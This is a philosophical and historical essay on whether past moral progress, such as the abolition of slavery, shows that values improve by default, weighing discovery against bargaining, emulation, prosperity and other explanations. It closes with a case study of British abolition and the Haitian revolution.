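# Historical moral progress as evidence that values improve by default

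## What a drift toward better values would mean, and what else could explain the record

Moral progress is change in values or practices that counts as an improvement by some stated moral standard. Over the last three centuries, for example, states outlawed slavery, parliaments extended the vote to poorer men and then to women, courts gave up torture, and many societies came to treat as equals people they had earlier ranked by birth, race or sex. Much of this is liberalization, meaning movement toward equal standing of persons, respect for individuals, and less coercion and violence. Few people deny that these changes happened, but how much they tell us about the future depends on why they happened. One possible explanation is default drift, a tendency for values to become more correct over time without anyone steering the whole process. If so, later generations will probably correct much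 of what the present one gets wrong. Another possible explanation is that the changes came from economic, military and political incentives against excluding people, in which case progress could stall or reverse once those incentives disappear.

The claim that values improve by default has three parts, which people often treat as one: values moved in one direction, the movement was reliable, meaning it would probably have happened under somewhat different circumstances too, and the direction was toward correct values. A trend can have a direction without being reliable, since fashions in dress can move one way for a century by accident. It can also be reliable without leading to correct values, as when a police state pushes attitudes toward obedience.

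Even the direction of moral change needs some care. Hopster (2019), in *Explaining historical moral convergence*, accepts that values have generally moved toward what most people now regard as progressive, and faster in the last two centuries. He also thinks the trend is less robust than its admirers suppose, and he attributes part of it to selection bias and a Western vantage point, since commitment to human equality has come and gone over the millennia. Hanson, in *Testing Moral Progress*, adds that societies moving in the same direction need not be moving closer together. He finds it far from obvious that moral opinion varies less across the world now than thousands of years ago.

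Defenders and critics of drift both tend to skip the question of how reliable the movement must be. Sauer, who defends a modest form of drift in *Moral Teleology* (2023), complains that critics usually attack a grander idea, with iron laws of progress and a final state of perfection. They seldom ask whether a tendency of better than 50 per cent would be enough, or whether it has to be 99. He claims only that some mechanisms "more or less reliably" push some societies toward some improvement. Drift in this sense still depends on people's efforts. Abolitionists and suffragists worked very hard for what they got, and the claim is that efforts like theirs tend to win out over efforts in other directions, although nobody directs the overall result.

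The word "correct" is harder still, because its meaning depends on a philosophical dispute. Moral realists hold that there are moral truths independent of what anyone thinks or wants, and antirealists deny it. For a realist, slavery could have been wrong in ancient Athens even if every Athenian approved, and values improve when they come closer to such truths. An antirealist needs another account of "correct". The crudest is simple subjectivism, the view that a person who calls an act wrong is reporting her own disapproval of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Disagreement* gives the example of Jane, who says that eating meat is wrong, and Eric, who says it is permissible. On this view, both statements can be true, and they do not contradict each other. If "correct" is understood this way, the third part of the drift claim means only that history moved toward the speaker's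 present attitudes.

MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, suggests a better translation, in which the antirealist replaces the realist's "correct moral view" with the preferences she would have after some ideal process of reflection. Present values can fall short of that standard, since people might reject on reflection what they now accept. But two people who reflect differently may arrive at different preferences, and then history can drift toward correct values by one person's standard and away from them by the other's. Sauer is an antirealist who believes in moral progress, so the philosophical dispute over realism and the historical dispute over progress do not always divide people the same way.

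### Judging the past by the values it produced

Either meaning raises a difficulty, because people who judge that history moved toward good values learned their idea of good values from that same history. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse make this point in Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay on whether humanity will come to agree about what is good. They say it is trivial that values have trended toward modern values, and that modern values shape the people who do the judging. In a footnote, MacAskill borrows an image from Douglas Hofstadter in which friends spread along a beach at sunset each see the sun's reflection run across the water straight to them. Similarly, a medieval bishop looking back over earlier centuries could have concluded that values had been moving toward his own.

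Huemer (2016), a moral realist, argues in *A Liberal Realist Answer to Debunking Skepticism* that the worldwide liberal trend is evidence of moral truth. But he acknowledges the danger of "bootstrapping", which is assuming that one's own moral beliefs are right and then inferring that the culture behind them must be well attuned to morality.

Sauer has two replies. The first is that every field, including science and technology, judges its past by present criteria, and nobody thinks worse of them for it. The comparison is limited, because people with quite different ideas of good medicine can still agree on whether a vaccine lowers the death rate, and morality has no obvious test of that sort. His second reply is better. He argues that later moral standards grew out of earlier ones, as people protested under the old rules, tried new ones and found that these suited more of them. By contrast,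 if a society of chess players woke up one morning as poker players and declared chess inferior, the verdict would be arbitrary. If he is right, the old standards supplied reasons for the change, and a historian can check case by case whether they did. Some doubt remains, because a long chain of steps, each acceptable to the people who took it, could end almost anywhere.

The circularity is also worse for some standards than for others. Enslaved people revolted in antiquity, so the judgement that slavery harms the enslaved does not depend on a modern education. The judgement that a good society prizes individual self-expression may well depend on one. Anyone who claims progress should therefore say by which standard. The circularity affects only the claim that values moved in the right direction, since whether they moved, and why, are ordinary historical questions.

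### Six explanations and what they predict

The discovery explanation holds that values changed because people recognized moral truths or better moral arguments. It does not require moral realism, since people can also discover that their actions violate their own commitments. Hopster, who argues for antirealism, lists such consistency reasoning among the causes of liberal change. Rival explanations are usually debunking ones, which account for why people hold a moral belief without relying on its being true. A belief explained this way may still be true. In Huemer's example, moral beliefs planted by a capricious hypnotist might be true by luck, but the fact that someone held them would be no evidence that they were.

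On the bargaining explanation, rulers conceded rights because an excluded group could harm or help them, for instance by striking, rioting, paying taxes or serving in the army. On the emulation explanation, states adopted reforms because rivals, patrons or admired states had them or demanded them. The Forethought essay cites the democratic values that Germany and Japan embraced after the Second World War. It also cites a smaller case, within one country, in which outside pressure changed what people believed. Polygamy was a defining practice of the Mormon Church until the US federal government pressed the Church to end it. In 1890 the Church's president announced a divine revelation against plural marriage, and today most Mormons disapprove of it. Their disapproval may be sincere even though it began with outside pressure, so the sincerity of a moral belief is poor evidence of where it came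 from.

According to the group-success explanation, values spread because the groups that held them grew, won or attracted imitators. Sauer bases his theory on a version of this. He argues that people join and copy societies that treat them better, so competition between societies favours norms that serve human interests. One of his examples is medieval Magdeburg, whose law no longer held a father responsible for a murder committed by his son. More than 80 cities copied its charter, laws and institutions. If Sauer is right, the group-success explanation undermines the case for moral progress less than it seems to, because the values that spread have some connection with what is good for people. But that connection is weakest for people who can neither move nor choose which society to imitate.

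According to the prosperity explanation, people become more tolerant and inclusive as life becomes richer and safer. Hanson prefers it to moral learning because one of the two main dimensions along which national values differ rises and falls with national wealth. The last of the six, the single-wave explanation, is that a contingent change, which could easily have gone differently under similar conditions, began in one place and spread. Sauer observes that human rights, animal rights and the idea of a universal morality first emerged in Western societies and spread only later. A single origin is compatible with moral discovery, since scientific findings also have to start somewhere. But if a hundred countries learned their values from one source, their agreement does not provide a hundred independent pieces of evidence.

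| Explanation | Timing of reform | Groups without power | Separate societies | When conditions change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery | Follows new arguments, experience or reflection | Gain too, once others accept the argument | Reach similar values on their own | Gains mostly last |
| Bargaining | Follows a rise in the group's leverage | Gain little | Reform wherever similar leverage appears | Rights weaken as leverage goes |
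| Emulation | Follows pressure or example from abroad | Gain only if leading states favour them | Reform in clusters, along ties of power and prestige | Values follow whichever states lead next |
| Group success | Follows the growth, victory or fame of the groups with those values | Gain only if their inclusion helps the group | Become alike where the same norms help groups compete | Values shift toward whatever wins now |
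| Prosperity | Follows rising wealth and safety | Gain somewhat, as fear and scarcity ease | Liberalize as they grow rich, whatever their past | Tolerance falls after an economic collapse |
| Single wave | Starts once, then spreads by contact | Gain only if the first change happened to cover them | Stay as they were if the wave does not reach them | Nothing restarts the wave if it dies out |

Most real reforms will fit several rows, and the single wave can combine with any of the others because it concerns how often a change began more than why. The timing of reforms is hard to explain as discovery. If people are learning moral truths, Hanson argues, the pace of change should track how fast they gain relevant experience or how carefully they think, and it is then unclear why so much of the learning happened in the last two hundred years. Societies that know of each other's views should also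 learn at about the same time, so discovery doesn't explain the large differences between them at any one time. Sauer treats timing as a puzzle for every theory of moral change.

### Whether past progress carries forward

In their essay for Forethought, MacAskill and Moorhouse ask whether most people with power would, under reasonably good conditions, come to an accurate view of what is good and act on it. This is a more demanding question than whether drift exists. They consider past progress at best a weak argument for hope. The argument is that if values improved because people became wiser and better educated, more education should bring more improvement. Besides the circularity problem, they give three other explanations for the world's move toward liberal values.

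One explanation is that modern values spread because of contingent historical events. They suggest that modern values might be less individualistic if China had had the industrial revolution, and much more authoritarian if Germany had won the Second World War or the Soviet Union the Cold War. Another explanation is that post-industrial technology favours liberal and egalitarian views, perhaps because societies with such views do better economically, which combines the explanations from prosperity and group success. Globalization may also reward moral conformity, because shared values lower the risk of war and ease trade, an explanation close to emulation. They conclude that past progress does not lead to further progress on any of these accounts. The point about technology matters for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do nearly all work that people now do. Human labour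 might then have no economic value, and societies would lose whatever advantage they now get from free and educated workers.

The what-ifs about China and the Cold War are conjectures, and the essay offers no test to distinguish a lucky wave from a robust one. Conformity might also preserve liberal values for a long time, even if it gave nobody a reason to improve them.

MacAskill and Moorhouse then argue that people overrate how much progress there has been, because successes are more salient than failures and pointing out moral regress often means defending a view that others now find unacceptable. Their examples show how much depends on the standard. They estimate that the US would now have over a billion people if its fertility had never dropped below four children per woman, so a total utilitarian, who judges outcomes by the sum of wellbeing, might count the move to smaller families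 as an enormous loss. Someone who judges by women's control over their own lives could count the same change as a gain. The growth of imprisonment looks bad by more standards, since it adds suffering and also conflicts with the liberal aim of reducing coercion. Rising meat production and the spread of factory farming are regress for anyone whose moral circle, the set of beings whose interests count for their own sake, includes animals, but may not be for someone whose circle includes only humans. MacAskill and Moorhouse concede that all such cases are open to dispute, even among utilitarians.

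Their remaining objection applies even if progress was real and its cause dependable. Women, workers and racial minorities made gains partly because they could persuade, protest, strike and build movements. Chickens cannot do this, and neither could digital minds designed never to complain, or people who will exist only if someone decides to create them. A mechanism that depends on self-advocacy could have worked very well for three centuries and still do nothing for any of these groups. The objection is compatible with past drift, but it limits what a believer in drift can expect next. Groups that cannot advocate for themselves are therefore an unusually good test of what the mechanism was.

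### How much a single case can show

A historical case helps to decide between explanations only to the extent that they predict different things about it. Suppose, with numbers chosen for illustration, that someone starts at even odds between discovery and all its rivals together. A reform then occurs that had a probability of 0.8 under discovery and 0.7 under the rivals. Bayes's rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, raises the probability of discovery only slightly, from 50 per cent to 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.7), or about 53 per cent. Now suppose instead that the reform benefits a group with no leverage and no foreign sponsor, and that it had a probability of only 0.5 under discovery and 0.1 under the rivals. The probability of discovery then rises to 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.1), or about 83 per cent. The second reform is much stronger evidence for discovery, even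 though discovery made it less likely than the first, because the strength of the evidence depends on the ratio between the two probabilities.

It would take about twelve independent reforms of the weaker kind to move the estimate as far, and such reforms are seldom independent. If twelve states copied one reform from the same neighbour, they count for little more than a single case, and the estimate stays near 53 per cent. Hopster similarly points out that the liberal trends on different issues influenced one another, so it is less of a coincidence that they all point the same way.

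Missing reforms are also evidence. If the powerless group had not gained its reform, the probabilities to compare would be 0.5 and 0.9, and the probability of discovery would fall to about 36 per cent. It also matters which rival explanations one groups together. A reform that a government grants under threat of revolution may be very likely on the bargaining explanation and rather unlikely on the prosperity explanation, so it can help distinguish those two while providing little evidence about discovery. Often several explanations predict the same reform but at different times, and then its date is better evidence than the fact that it happened.

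## The argument that moral convergence shows moral truth

Philosophers who doubt that there are moral truths have long argued that if such truths existed and people could discover them, cultures would not disagree so much about slavery, sex and war. Michael Huemer replies in *A Liberal Realist Answer to Debunking Skepticism* that if disagreement counts against moral realism, growing agreement should count in its favour. He thinks agreement has grown a great deal over the last few centuries. This is the most direct argument from the historical record to the discovery explanation.

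### Huemer's case

Huemer thinks the world is coming to agree on liberalism, by which he means moral equality, respect for the individual, and opposition to gratuitous coercion and violence. A conservative and a social democrat can both be liberals in this sense. He stresses that these values fit together, since someone who regards other people as equals has a reason to respect them and not to coerce them. For contrast, he invents "schliberalism", which combines the unrelated views that fetuses have rights, that pleasure is good, and that breaking promises is permissible.

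He finds movement toward liberalism on almost every issue he looks at. The murder rate in Europe fell from about 35 per 100,000 people a year in 1300 to about 3 today. Most of the world abolished torture over four centuries, and every country outlawed slavery over two. Women gained the vote, and the US ended legal segregation in the 1960s. By modern standards the world had no democracies in 1800, but by 2010 about half of all countries were democratic. He thinks beliefs changed along with laws. He even argues that Britain lost its empire because it had a conscience, not because it lacked power, since Genghis Khan would have executed a Gandhi. That is debatable, because mass non-cooperation also made India expensive to govern. His confidence that democracy was about to take over the globe also looks less justified now. By 2019, Hopster noted that some countries had clearly weakened their commitment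 to liberal values over the previous decade.

Cofnas (2019), in *A debunking explanation for moral progress*, lays out Huemer's reasoning in steps, which come to roughly this:

1. Societies have converged on liberal values across many separate issues.
2. If moral realism is true, we should expect convergence.
3. If moral realism is false, we should expect values to diverge.
4. Explanations that do without moral truth account for each change separately, and so make the overall pattern a coincidence.
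5. Realism therefore explains the pattern best, and liberalism is probably the moral truth.

This is an inference to the best explanation, so its strength depends on how weak the other explanations are. Huemer first considers genetic explanations. Liberal values might help people leave more descendants in all societies, in none, or only in modern ones. If they always helped, it is odd that they failed to evolve in 200,000 years of human existence and then appeared within recorded history. If they never helped, evolution can explain why people used to be illiberal, but Huemer welcomes that because it debunks only the illiberal beliefs. If they began to help recently, the change was still far too fast for evolution to explain. Explicit racism was respectable in the US until the 1960s, and there is no reason to think that racists then started having fewer children.

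People might also have inherited a disposition to be harsh when life is poor and dangerous and tolerant when it is rich and safe. Huemer answers that aristocrats were rich and safe and did most of the oppressing, and that humans have lived in rich societies too briefly to evolve a disposition specific to them. A theory by Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell, which Cofnas describes, avoids the second objection. In prehistory, outsiders sometimes brought disease and competition for food, and sometimes trade and mates, so a disposition to shut them out or let them in according to circumstances would have been useful long before anyone was rich. Cofnas replies that this explanation is incomplete, because men never oppressed women out of fear of them as dangerous outsiders.

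Huemer objects to cultural explanations because they account for only one reform at a time, not because culture changes too slowly. Lincoln may have freed most American slaves as a war measure, but that doesn't explain why every other country abolished slavery too. If industry made slavery unprofitable everywhere, other causes must have made women's suffrage popular, discredited torture, and made war seem less glorious, all at about the same time. Huemer finds this incredible. He concludes that the changes were not a random walk, because they fit a single ethical outlook, kept the same direction for centuries, and reached nearly every society.

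### How reformers would find moral truths

A realist also has to explain how moral truth could affect what people believe. Huemer assumes that people have a general capacity for a priori knowledge, meaning knowledge that does not rest on observation, and can apply it to ethics as well as mathematics. Emotion, upbringing and inherited dispositions bias their judgments. Some people are less biased than others, so at any time a few notice some of their society's moral errors, though their views rarely differ greatly from those around them. John Locke, for example, argued for religious toleration but refused it to atheists because he thought promises and oaths could not bind them. Once a society had accepted toleration among believers, later reformers could ask why it excluded atheists.

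Huemer thinks reformers tend to win because they are on average more rational and more influential than their opponents. In his example, a talented writer who favours tolerance of homosexuality will persuade more people than a steel worker who opposes it. Small steps then add up over centuries, without anyone having to see the whole truth. He also argues that people have obvious evolutionary and cultural reasons to favour their own group and admire conquest, so the liberal belief in equality looks like the result of overcoming a bias.

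However, this mechanism would produce a trend whichever way educated people leaned. If writers and professors shared a taste that had nothing to do with truth, and each generation of them moved the public a little in that direction, the record would look much the same. Huemer also quotes eminent thinkers who leaned the other way. Aristotle approved of war to capture slaves, and Nietzsche and Zola praised war itself. Hopster adds that the people who drove moral change were mostly "interest groups pushing to be given their due", and seldom experts working out difficult moral problems.

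Huemer compares ethics with the sciences to argue that moral convergence is a sign of discovery. Early societies also disagreed about nature. Some ancient Egyptians believed that the Earth was the child of Sky and Moisture, and the Iroquois believed that a muskrat had piled up the continents on a turtle's back. Scientific beliefs then grew more technical, and societies converged on them once they encountered the theories and the evidence. Huemer expects the same pattern wherever people have some access to objective facts, and he finds it in ethics.

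Hassan (2019), in *Moral Disagreement and Arational Convergence*, doubts the comparison between moral and scientific agreement. Scientists who disagree usually agree about which observation or experiment would settle the matter. People arguing about ethics use analogies, thought experiments and appeals to empathy, but they do not agree on how much any of these should count. When they do come to agree, the causes may therefore be unrelated to truth. In a 1936 experiment by M. A. Sherif, people in a dark room watched a spot of light that appeared to move. They perceived very different movements at first, but their answers converged when they had to describe the movements to the group. Political pressure can also produce agreement on a larger scale. Danish nobles of the tenth century had good reasons to become Christian, including a threat from the Germans and the wealth of the Christians they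 met, but none of these reasons bore on whether Christianity was true.

Hassan concludes that a realist must show from history that good arguments changed people's minds. But he recognizes that isolated episodes of conformity or coercion don't explain a broad trend well. Huemer's critics need a cause, or a few connected causes, that changed views on many issues in many places at once.

### Self-interest and empathy

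Cofnas explains moral convergence without appealing to moral insight. Most people dislike being beaten, forced to work for someone else's benefit, ordered about or killed. Nomadic foragers restrained would-be tyrants for this reason, before hierarchical farming societies displaced them. Since then, he argues, majorities that gained some power have often used it to demand better treatment for themselves. This took a long time because peasants usually can't resist an army the way a dozen hunters can restrain a bully.

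This explains why people win rights for themselves, but not why rights then spread to others. Part of Cofnas's answer is that one group's success encourages others to claim the same rights. In 1780 an enslaved woman in Massachusetts, later known as Elizabeth Freeman, heard a public reading of the state's new constitution, which said that all men are born free and equal. She sued for her freedom and won. Cofnas asks why, if moral truth moved the men who claimed these rights, they did not see at once that others had them too. Huemer could reply that his reformers see only a little further than their neighbours, as Locke did. Cofnas also presumes that Freeman won because Massachusetts already had a strong abolitionist movement, so other people's convictions helped her win.

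Empathy is another part of Cofnas's answer. People tend to feel for those they live among, unless fear or hatred prevents it, and *Uncle Tom's Cabin* turned many white readers against slavery by portraying slaves as harmless and abused. Safety then strengthens empathy. He argues that people had never enjoyed violence, and that as states became better at preventing it, people saw less of it and grew more sensitive to it. Europeans once watched criminals burn in public, later watched hangings, then moved the hangings indoors, and many countries eventually abolished execution. Violence can start to fall without values improving first. The American murder rate, for example, roughly halved after the early 1990s without any obvious change in what Americans thought of murder.

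Cofnas's reply explains well why so many issues moved together. Slavery, torture, despotism and conquest all hurt people who would rather be spared, so the coherence that impresses Huemer may just reflect what weak people want. The reply also fits the limits of liberalism, since equality has gone much further within countries than between them. The US government spends less than 1 per cent of its budget on foreign aid, and in a 2017 survey of likely voters, 57 per cent thought it spent too much and 6 per cent too little. If people were learning that all persons are equal, one might expect borders to matter less by now, although Huemer can say that the learning is unfinished. The reply explains the timing less well, because people always disliked being enslaved, and Cofnas says little about why their chances of doing something about it improved so much in the last two hundred years.

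Cofnas holds that convergence by itself supports neither realism nor antirealism. But he also makes a much stronger claim, that if his explanation is the better one, liberal beliefs probably do not correspond to objective truth. To illustrate the difference, start at even odds on realism, and suppose the historical record had a probability of 0.5 if realism is true and only 0.01 if it is false, because it would then require a string of coincidences. The record raises the probability of realism to 0.5 / 0.51, or about 98 per cent. If Cofnas is right that the record was just as likely without moral truths, both probabilities are 0.5, and the probability of realism stays at 50 per cent. A lower probability would require a reason to think that the sources of liberal belief are unreliable.

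Cofnas argues that biologists can explain empathy by the benefits of helping kin and those who help in return, without appealing to moral truth. The philosopher Colin Marshall holds that empathy is nonetheless a way of perceiving that something is wrong. Cofnas puts the burden of proof on the realist here, and the history of liberal reform cannot show whether he is right to do so.

### A realism based on self-interest

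Self-interest might also track moral truth, depending on what moral truth is. Arvan (2021), in *From Rational Self-Interest to Liberalism*, thinks Cofnas has refuted Huemer's argument only for one kind of realism, on which a moral truth is a special kind of fact that does not depend on what anyone wants. A tradition going back to Thomas Hobbes instead identifies moral truths with facts about what it is rational for people to do given their own ends, including ends that come from sympathy. On this view, people who follow their long-term interests toward liberal institutions are finding moral truths, and Cofnas's history supports realism after all.

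Several philosophers have tried to explain why people's interests would lead their moral views to converge. David Gauthier argues that people who trade and compete for scarce goods also harm one another, for example through pollution, so each has a reason to accept joint restraints, which others will freely accept only if they are fair. Arvan's theory starts from uncertainty about the future, which makes it prudent to avoid the risks of theft, lying or murder. In Peter Vanderschraaf's models, bargainers learn from experience and settle on conventions close to equal division. These theories propose different mechanisms, so Arvan thinks that studying how societies actually liberalized could confirm one and count against another. But someone like Cofnas could accept all of this evidence about the mechanism and still decline to call the result moral truth.

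Some kings and slaveholders benefited greatly from oppression all their lives. Arvan grants that such cases raise the question of whether moral requirements apply to everyone in all circumstances. His main answer is that oppressed people eventually revolt, so over generations oppression does oppressors more harm than good. This kind of realism offers little reassurance to anyone who hopes that values improve by default. If slavery is wrong because slaves can eventually make it harmful to slaveholders, then the moral truth depends on slaves having that power. A society could have fully correct values and still neglect a group without such power, unless the society's members happened to care about that group.

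### Shared conditions and conformity

Another answer to the charge of coincidence is Hopster's point that the liberal trends were not independent. Campaigners for racial and for sexual equality in the US influenced one another through their common appeal to rights. The American Revolution set a precedent for the French one, and India's independence movement inspired others. Governments negotiated the Universal Declaration of Human Rights of 1948 together in the United Nations, after a war that had affected most of their countries. Hopster says that, given how readily people conform, centuries of globalization could be expected to move values in roughly the same direction.

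That explains why the changes happened together but not why they were liberal, as Hopster admits, so he adds further causes. Many societies became more alike in wealth, technology and health, and so faced similar problems. Since moral norms usually help people cooperate, this encouraged similar norms. The experience of Nazi rule strengthened the reaction against racism and aggression. People also dislike being inconsistent. If a friend asks a dog owner who abhors dog fighting why she eats factory-farmed meat, she may have to name a relevant difference or change her mind. Hopster concedes that a demand for consistency can also make people less inclusive.

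Cofnas objects that this makes global culture's liberalism partly an accident, whereas he sees pressure toward liberalism inside every society. The disagreement matters in practice because a conformist world would follow an illiberal leader about as readily as a liberal one. Hopster considers it a strength that his explanation covers moral regress and divergence as well as progress. This is also a weakness, because the causes he lists could have produced any of these outcomes and so do not predict the one that occurred.

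Some of the causes Hopster cites are also forms of learning. He writes that historical experience can give people insight into which norms lead to suffering and which to flourishing. Someone who concluded in 1945 that racist government leads to mass murder had discovered something, whether or not any mind-independent moral fact was involved. Hopster is therefore arguing against Huemer's intuitions of moral fact, which he thinks add nothing to an explanation that works without them. His argument leaves room for discovery in a wider sense, and he does not claim that history refutes realism. His best evidence against Huemer is the timing of abolition. People had disputed the morality of slavery well before the abolitionist movement gained momentum, and Hopster follows the philosopher Nigel Pleasants in arguing that abolitionists succeeded only once wage labour offered a workable alternative.

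### Wealth and the shape of learning

In *Testing Moral Progress*, Robin Hanson argues that steady trends in moral views count against moral learning. A rational learner cannot predict which way she will change her mind. If she thinks a claim 60 per cent likely and is sure that more reflection will bring her to 90, she should be at 90 already. Her beliefs should therefore change unpredictably, as in a random walk. Hanson thus draws the opposite conclusion from Huemer, who had taken the absence of a random walk as a sign that truth was influencing moral views.

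Hanson's objection is weaker than it first appears, because it concerns what the learner herself can foresee. Suppose she is 60 per cent confident in a claim and is waiting for evidence that will turn up 80 per cent of the time if the claim is true and 20 per cent of the time if it is false. By Bayes's rule, her confidence should rise to about 86 per cent if the evidence turns up and fall to about 27 per cent if it does not. Given her current beliefs, she should expect it to average 60 per cent, where it started. But if the claim is in fact true, the evidence usually turns up, and her confidence rises on average to about 74 per cent. Anyone who already accepts the claim should therefore expect learners to drift toward it. The objection still has some force, since people inside a long trend could have noticed it and adopted the views it was heading toward. To explain why most did not, Huemer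 has to assume that they were rather poor learners.

Hanson attributes the change in values to wealth, since even an unusual jump in a nation's wealth brings an unusual jump in its values. Within a nation, however, people who hold these values more strongly are not richer on average. Hanson notes that fertility, among other things, follows the same pattern. It is much lower in rich societies, even when rich people have about as many children as others. Huemer's illiberal aristocrats are then no great problem for Hanson's explanation, because living in a rich society may change people in ways that being personally rich does not. It is less clear why this would happen. Hanson suggests that wealth reduces the fear that once turned foragers into farmers, and that people in industrial societies are returning to forager values, but he does not base his argument on this.

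Huemer said his opponents lacked a single cause that moves many values at once, and wealth would be such a cause. Hanson asks why wealth, which he says must explain much of the variation anyway, should not explain all of it. One reason to doubt that it does is that the Massachusetts court that freed Elizabeth Freeman sat in a society far poorer than many present-day autocracies. Wealth also pays for schools, books, leisure and contact with strangers, which a realist may think people need to overcome their biases. The link between wealth and liberal values therefore weakens the inference to moral truth without showing that the values are mistaken.

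Hanson doubts that moral opinion varies less now than it did thousands of years ago, which is a more specific problem for Huemer's comparison with science. That comparison needs the kind of agreement found among astronomers in Japan, Egypt and Venezuela, who now give the same age for the Earth. If all societies moved in a liberal direction but stayed as far apart as before, the change looks more like the effect of a shared influence than like scientists settling a question.

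### Beliefs that could easily have been different

A more ambitious argument would debunk moral beliefs themselves. In 2006 the philosopher Sharon Street argued that natural selection, which favours whatever helps people reproduce, has shaped their moral attitudes. If this influence is unrelated to mind-independent moral truths, our beliefs would match those truths only by great luck. Any connection would need explaining, and biology seems to explain the attitudes without one. Huemer's point that values changed within decades is a real difficulty for an argument that relies on genes, but the argument can rely on history instead. Conformity, prejudice and reasoning from whatever values people already hold all shape moral belief, and they can pass on falsehoods as easily as truths. On this version, the speed of moral change suggests that these influences are strong.

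Huemer partly answers this by arguing that the historical accident of growing up in one culture does not debunk a belief. Whether the belief counts as knowledge depends on how the culture arrived at it. Most people who know that the Earth is about 4.5 billion years old took the figure from experts and could not explain how it was calculated. If they had been born in another century, they would have believed something else just as confidently. They still know the Earth's age, because their society's experts used a reliable method. This is a fair point, but Hassan doubts that ethics has an agreed method. Huemer also notes that people know mathematical facts even though these cause nothing either, but mathematicians can check each other's proofs.

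Even if the argument from history succeeds, it threatens only moral facts that have no causal effects and that people know by intuition. It does not threaten Arvan's facts about interests, which people can learn about in ordinary ways, or Sauer's progress without realism, which depends only on the reasons people had for moving from one standard to the next. Someone who agrees with Sauer can accept nearly all of Cofnas's history and still call the abolition of slavery progress.

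### When the cause of a trend stops

Huemer has good reason to say that the liberal trend calls for an explanation, since neither Cofnas nor Hopster dismisses it as a fluke. His inference from the trend to moral truth is weaker, because a long trend can have causes unrelated to truth. People in many rich countries, for example, grew taller for more than a century because children ate better and fell ill less often, and in several countries average height levelled off once those gains ran out.

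Liberal values could level off in the same way once whatever drives them runs out. Empathy for a group might last even after the group loses the means to resist, provided people stay safe and keep living among its members.

Huemer's own mechanism also requires reformers to be free to speak and to have enough standing to get a hearing. His explanation of abolition also assumes that people tend to abolish practices they regard as seriously unjust. This is a claim about behaviour, and it may hold only when people lose little by abolishing the practice. Even someone who accepts his whole argument would therefore want to know how much people lost by making past reforms.

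## Britain's abolition of the slave trade and slavery

Britain banned its slave trade in 1807 and passed an act to abolish slavery in most of its empire in 1833. The people who gained most could not vote in British elections, and nearly all of them lived across the Atlantic. Britain also gave up a very profitable trade. If people ever accept heavy losses because they recognize a moral truth, one would expect abolition to be an example. But enslaved people had more power than their distance and lack of a vote suggest, above all in Haiti, and the British campaign succeeded only when political changes unrelated to slavery gave it an opportunity.

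### From Quaker meetings to a national campaign

Philosophers and lawyers had called slavery contrary to nature since antiquity, and enslaved people had always run away and revolted. But free people had never organized a movement to abolish slavery itself before the eighteenth century. The Quakers, a pacifist Protestant sect, were the first religious community to oppose it consistently. Many Quakers owned or traded slaves, but from the 1680s some members in North America argued that slaveholding required violence and encouraged pride, both of which Quakers condemned. The historian Christopher Leslie Brown told the podcast 80,000 Hours that these dissenters got a hearing partly because the Quakers had no clergy to silence them. His book *Moral Capital* (2006) traces the origins of the British movement.

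The economic cost of giving up slaves also mattered. In Pennsylvania, where slavery was a small part of the economy, Quakers had made giving up slaves a condition of membership by the 1770s. In Barbados, whose economy depended on slave-grown sugar, Quaker objections failed. The two communities shared a religion and could draw on the same arguments, so the outcomes probably differed because Barbados had more to lose.

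Quakers in England agreed readily, since few of them owned slaves, but their wealthy members at first refused to lobby Parliament. Anthony Benezet, a Philadelphia Quaker, spread the argument in pamphlets he sent throughout the colonies and to England. John Wesley, the founder of Methodism, borrowed from him in his 1774 attack on slavery. In 1787 abolitionists founded a committee in London to coordinate local groups, publicize the cruelty of the trade and organize petitions. Kaufmann and Pape's *Explaining Costly International Moral Action* (1999) counts 102 petitions to Parliament in 1788 and 519 in 1791–92. The second campaign collected about 390,000 signatures, equal to almost a fifth of the adult male population.

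The House of Commons voted for abolition in 1792, but the House of Lords delayed it. War with revolutionary France then made conservatives suspicious of all reform, and especially of abolition, because it seemed like a French idea.

### Haiti and Napoleon

Enslaved people themselves did the most damage to slavery in these years. In 1791 they rebelled in Saint-Domingue, now Haiti, then the richest slave colony in the Americas. French officials there, who were short of troops to fight Spain and Britain, proclaimed emancipation in 1793, and the revolutionary government in Paris extended it to the other French colonies in 1794. In 1802 Napoleon restored slavery and sent armies to the Caribbean. French troops crushed the resistance in Guadeloupe, where slavery lasted until 1848. In Saint-Domingue an army of mostly former slaves fought on, yellow fever killed much of the French force, and Haiti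 declared its independence in 1804.

Former slaves in both colonies had the same rights under French law, but they kept their freedom only where they could defend it, as the bargaining explanation predicts. The reversal is also hard to explain by default drift, because France had abolished slavery in the name of the rights of man and abandoned that principle within a decade. But force does not fully explain the first French abolition, because France also freed people in colonies that had seen no rebellion on the scale of Saint-Domingue's.

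### The acts of 1807 and 1833

Kaufmann and Pape argue that Napoleon's decision helped the British abolitionists by letting them present abolition as proof of British moral superiority instead of a dangerous French experiment. A change of government then gave them their chance. William Pitt, the prime minister, had voted for abolition bills but never made them government policy. He died in January 1806, and the next government included several long-standing opponents of the trade. It first banned the trade to colonies captured from France, arguing that Britain would probably have to return them after the war and should not strengthen them first. Early in 1807, after gaining seats in an election, it abolished the British trade entirely.

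Few of the people who signed petitions could vote. But conservatives needed to show that they listened to the public, and abolition was one of the less damaging ways to do so. Extending the vote would have threatened their power, whereas the losses from abolition fell mainly overseas. Kaufmann and Pape call this kind of bargain a "saintly logroll", in which politicians who care little about a moral cause adopt it because they need the goodwill of people who do care. The bargaining was real but indirect, because the petitioners used what power they had over the government on behalf of people who had almost none.

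Abolitionists had expected planters to treat their slaves better once they could not import more, and slavery to decline as a result. When neither happened, they began a campaign for emancipation in 1823. Shortly after Christmas 1831, tens of thousands of enslaved people in Jamaica revolted. Militias led by planters killed hundreds of Black people, burned Methodist and Baptist churches, and tried to court-martial two missionaries. The reprisals disgusted much of the British public. They also allowed the abolitionist leader Thomas Buxton to warn the Commons in 1832 that the colonies faced civil war if slavery continued. The revolt helped abolition both as a threat and through its effect on British opinion, and it is hard to say which mattered more.

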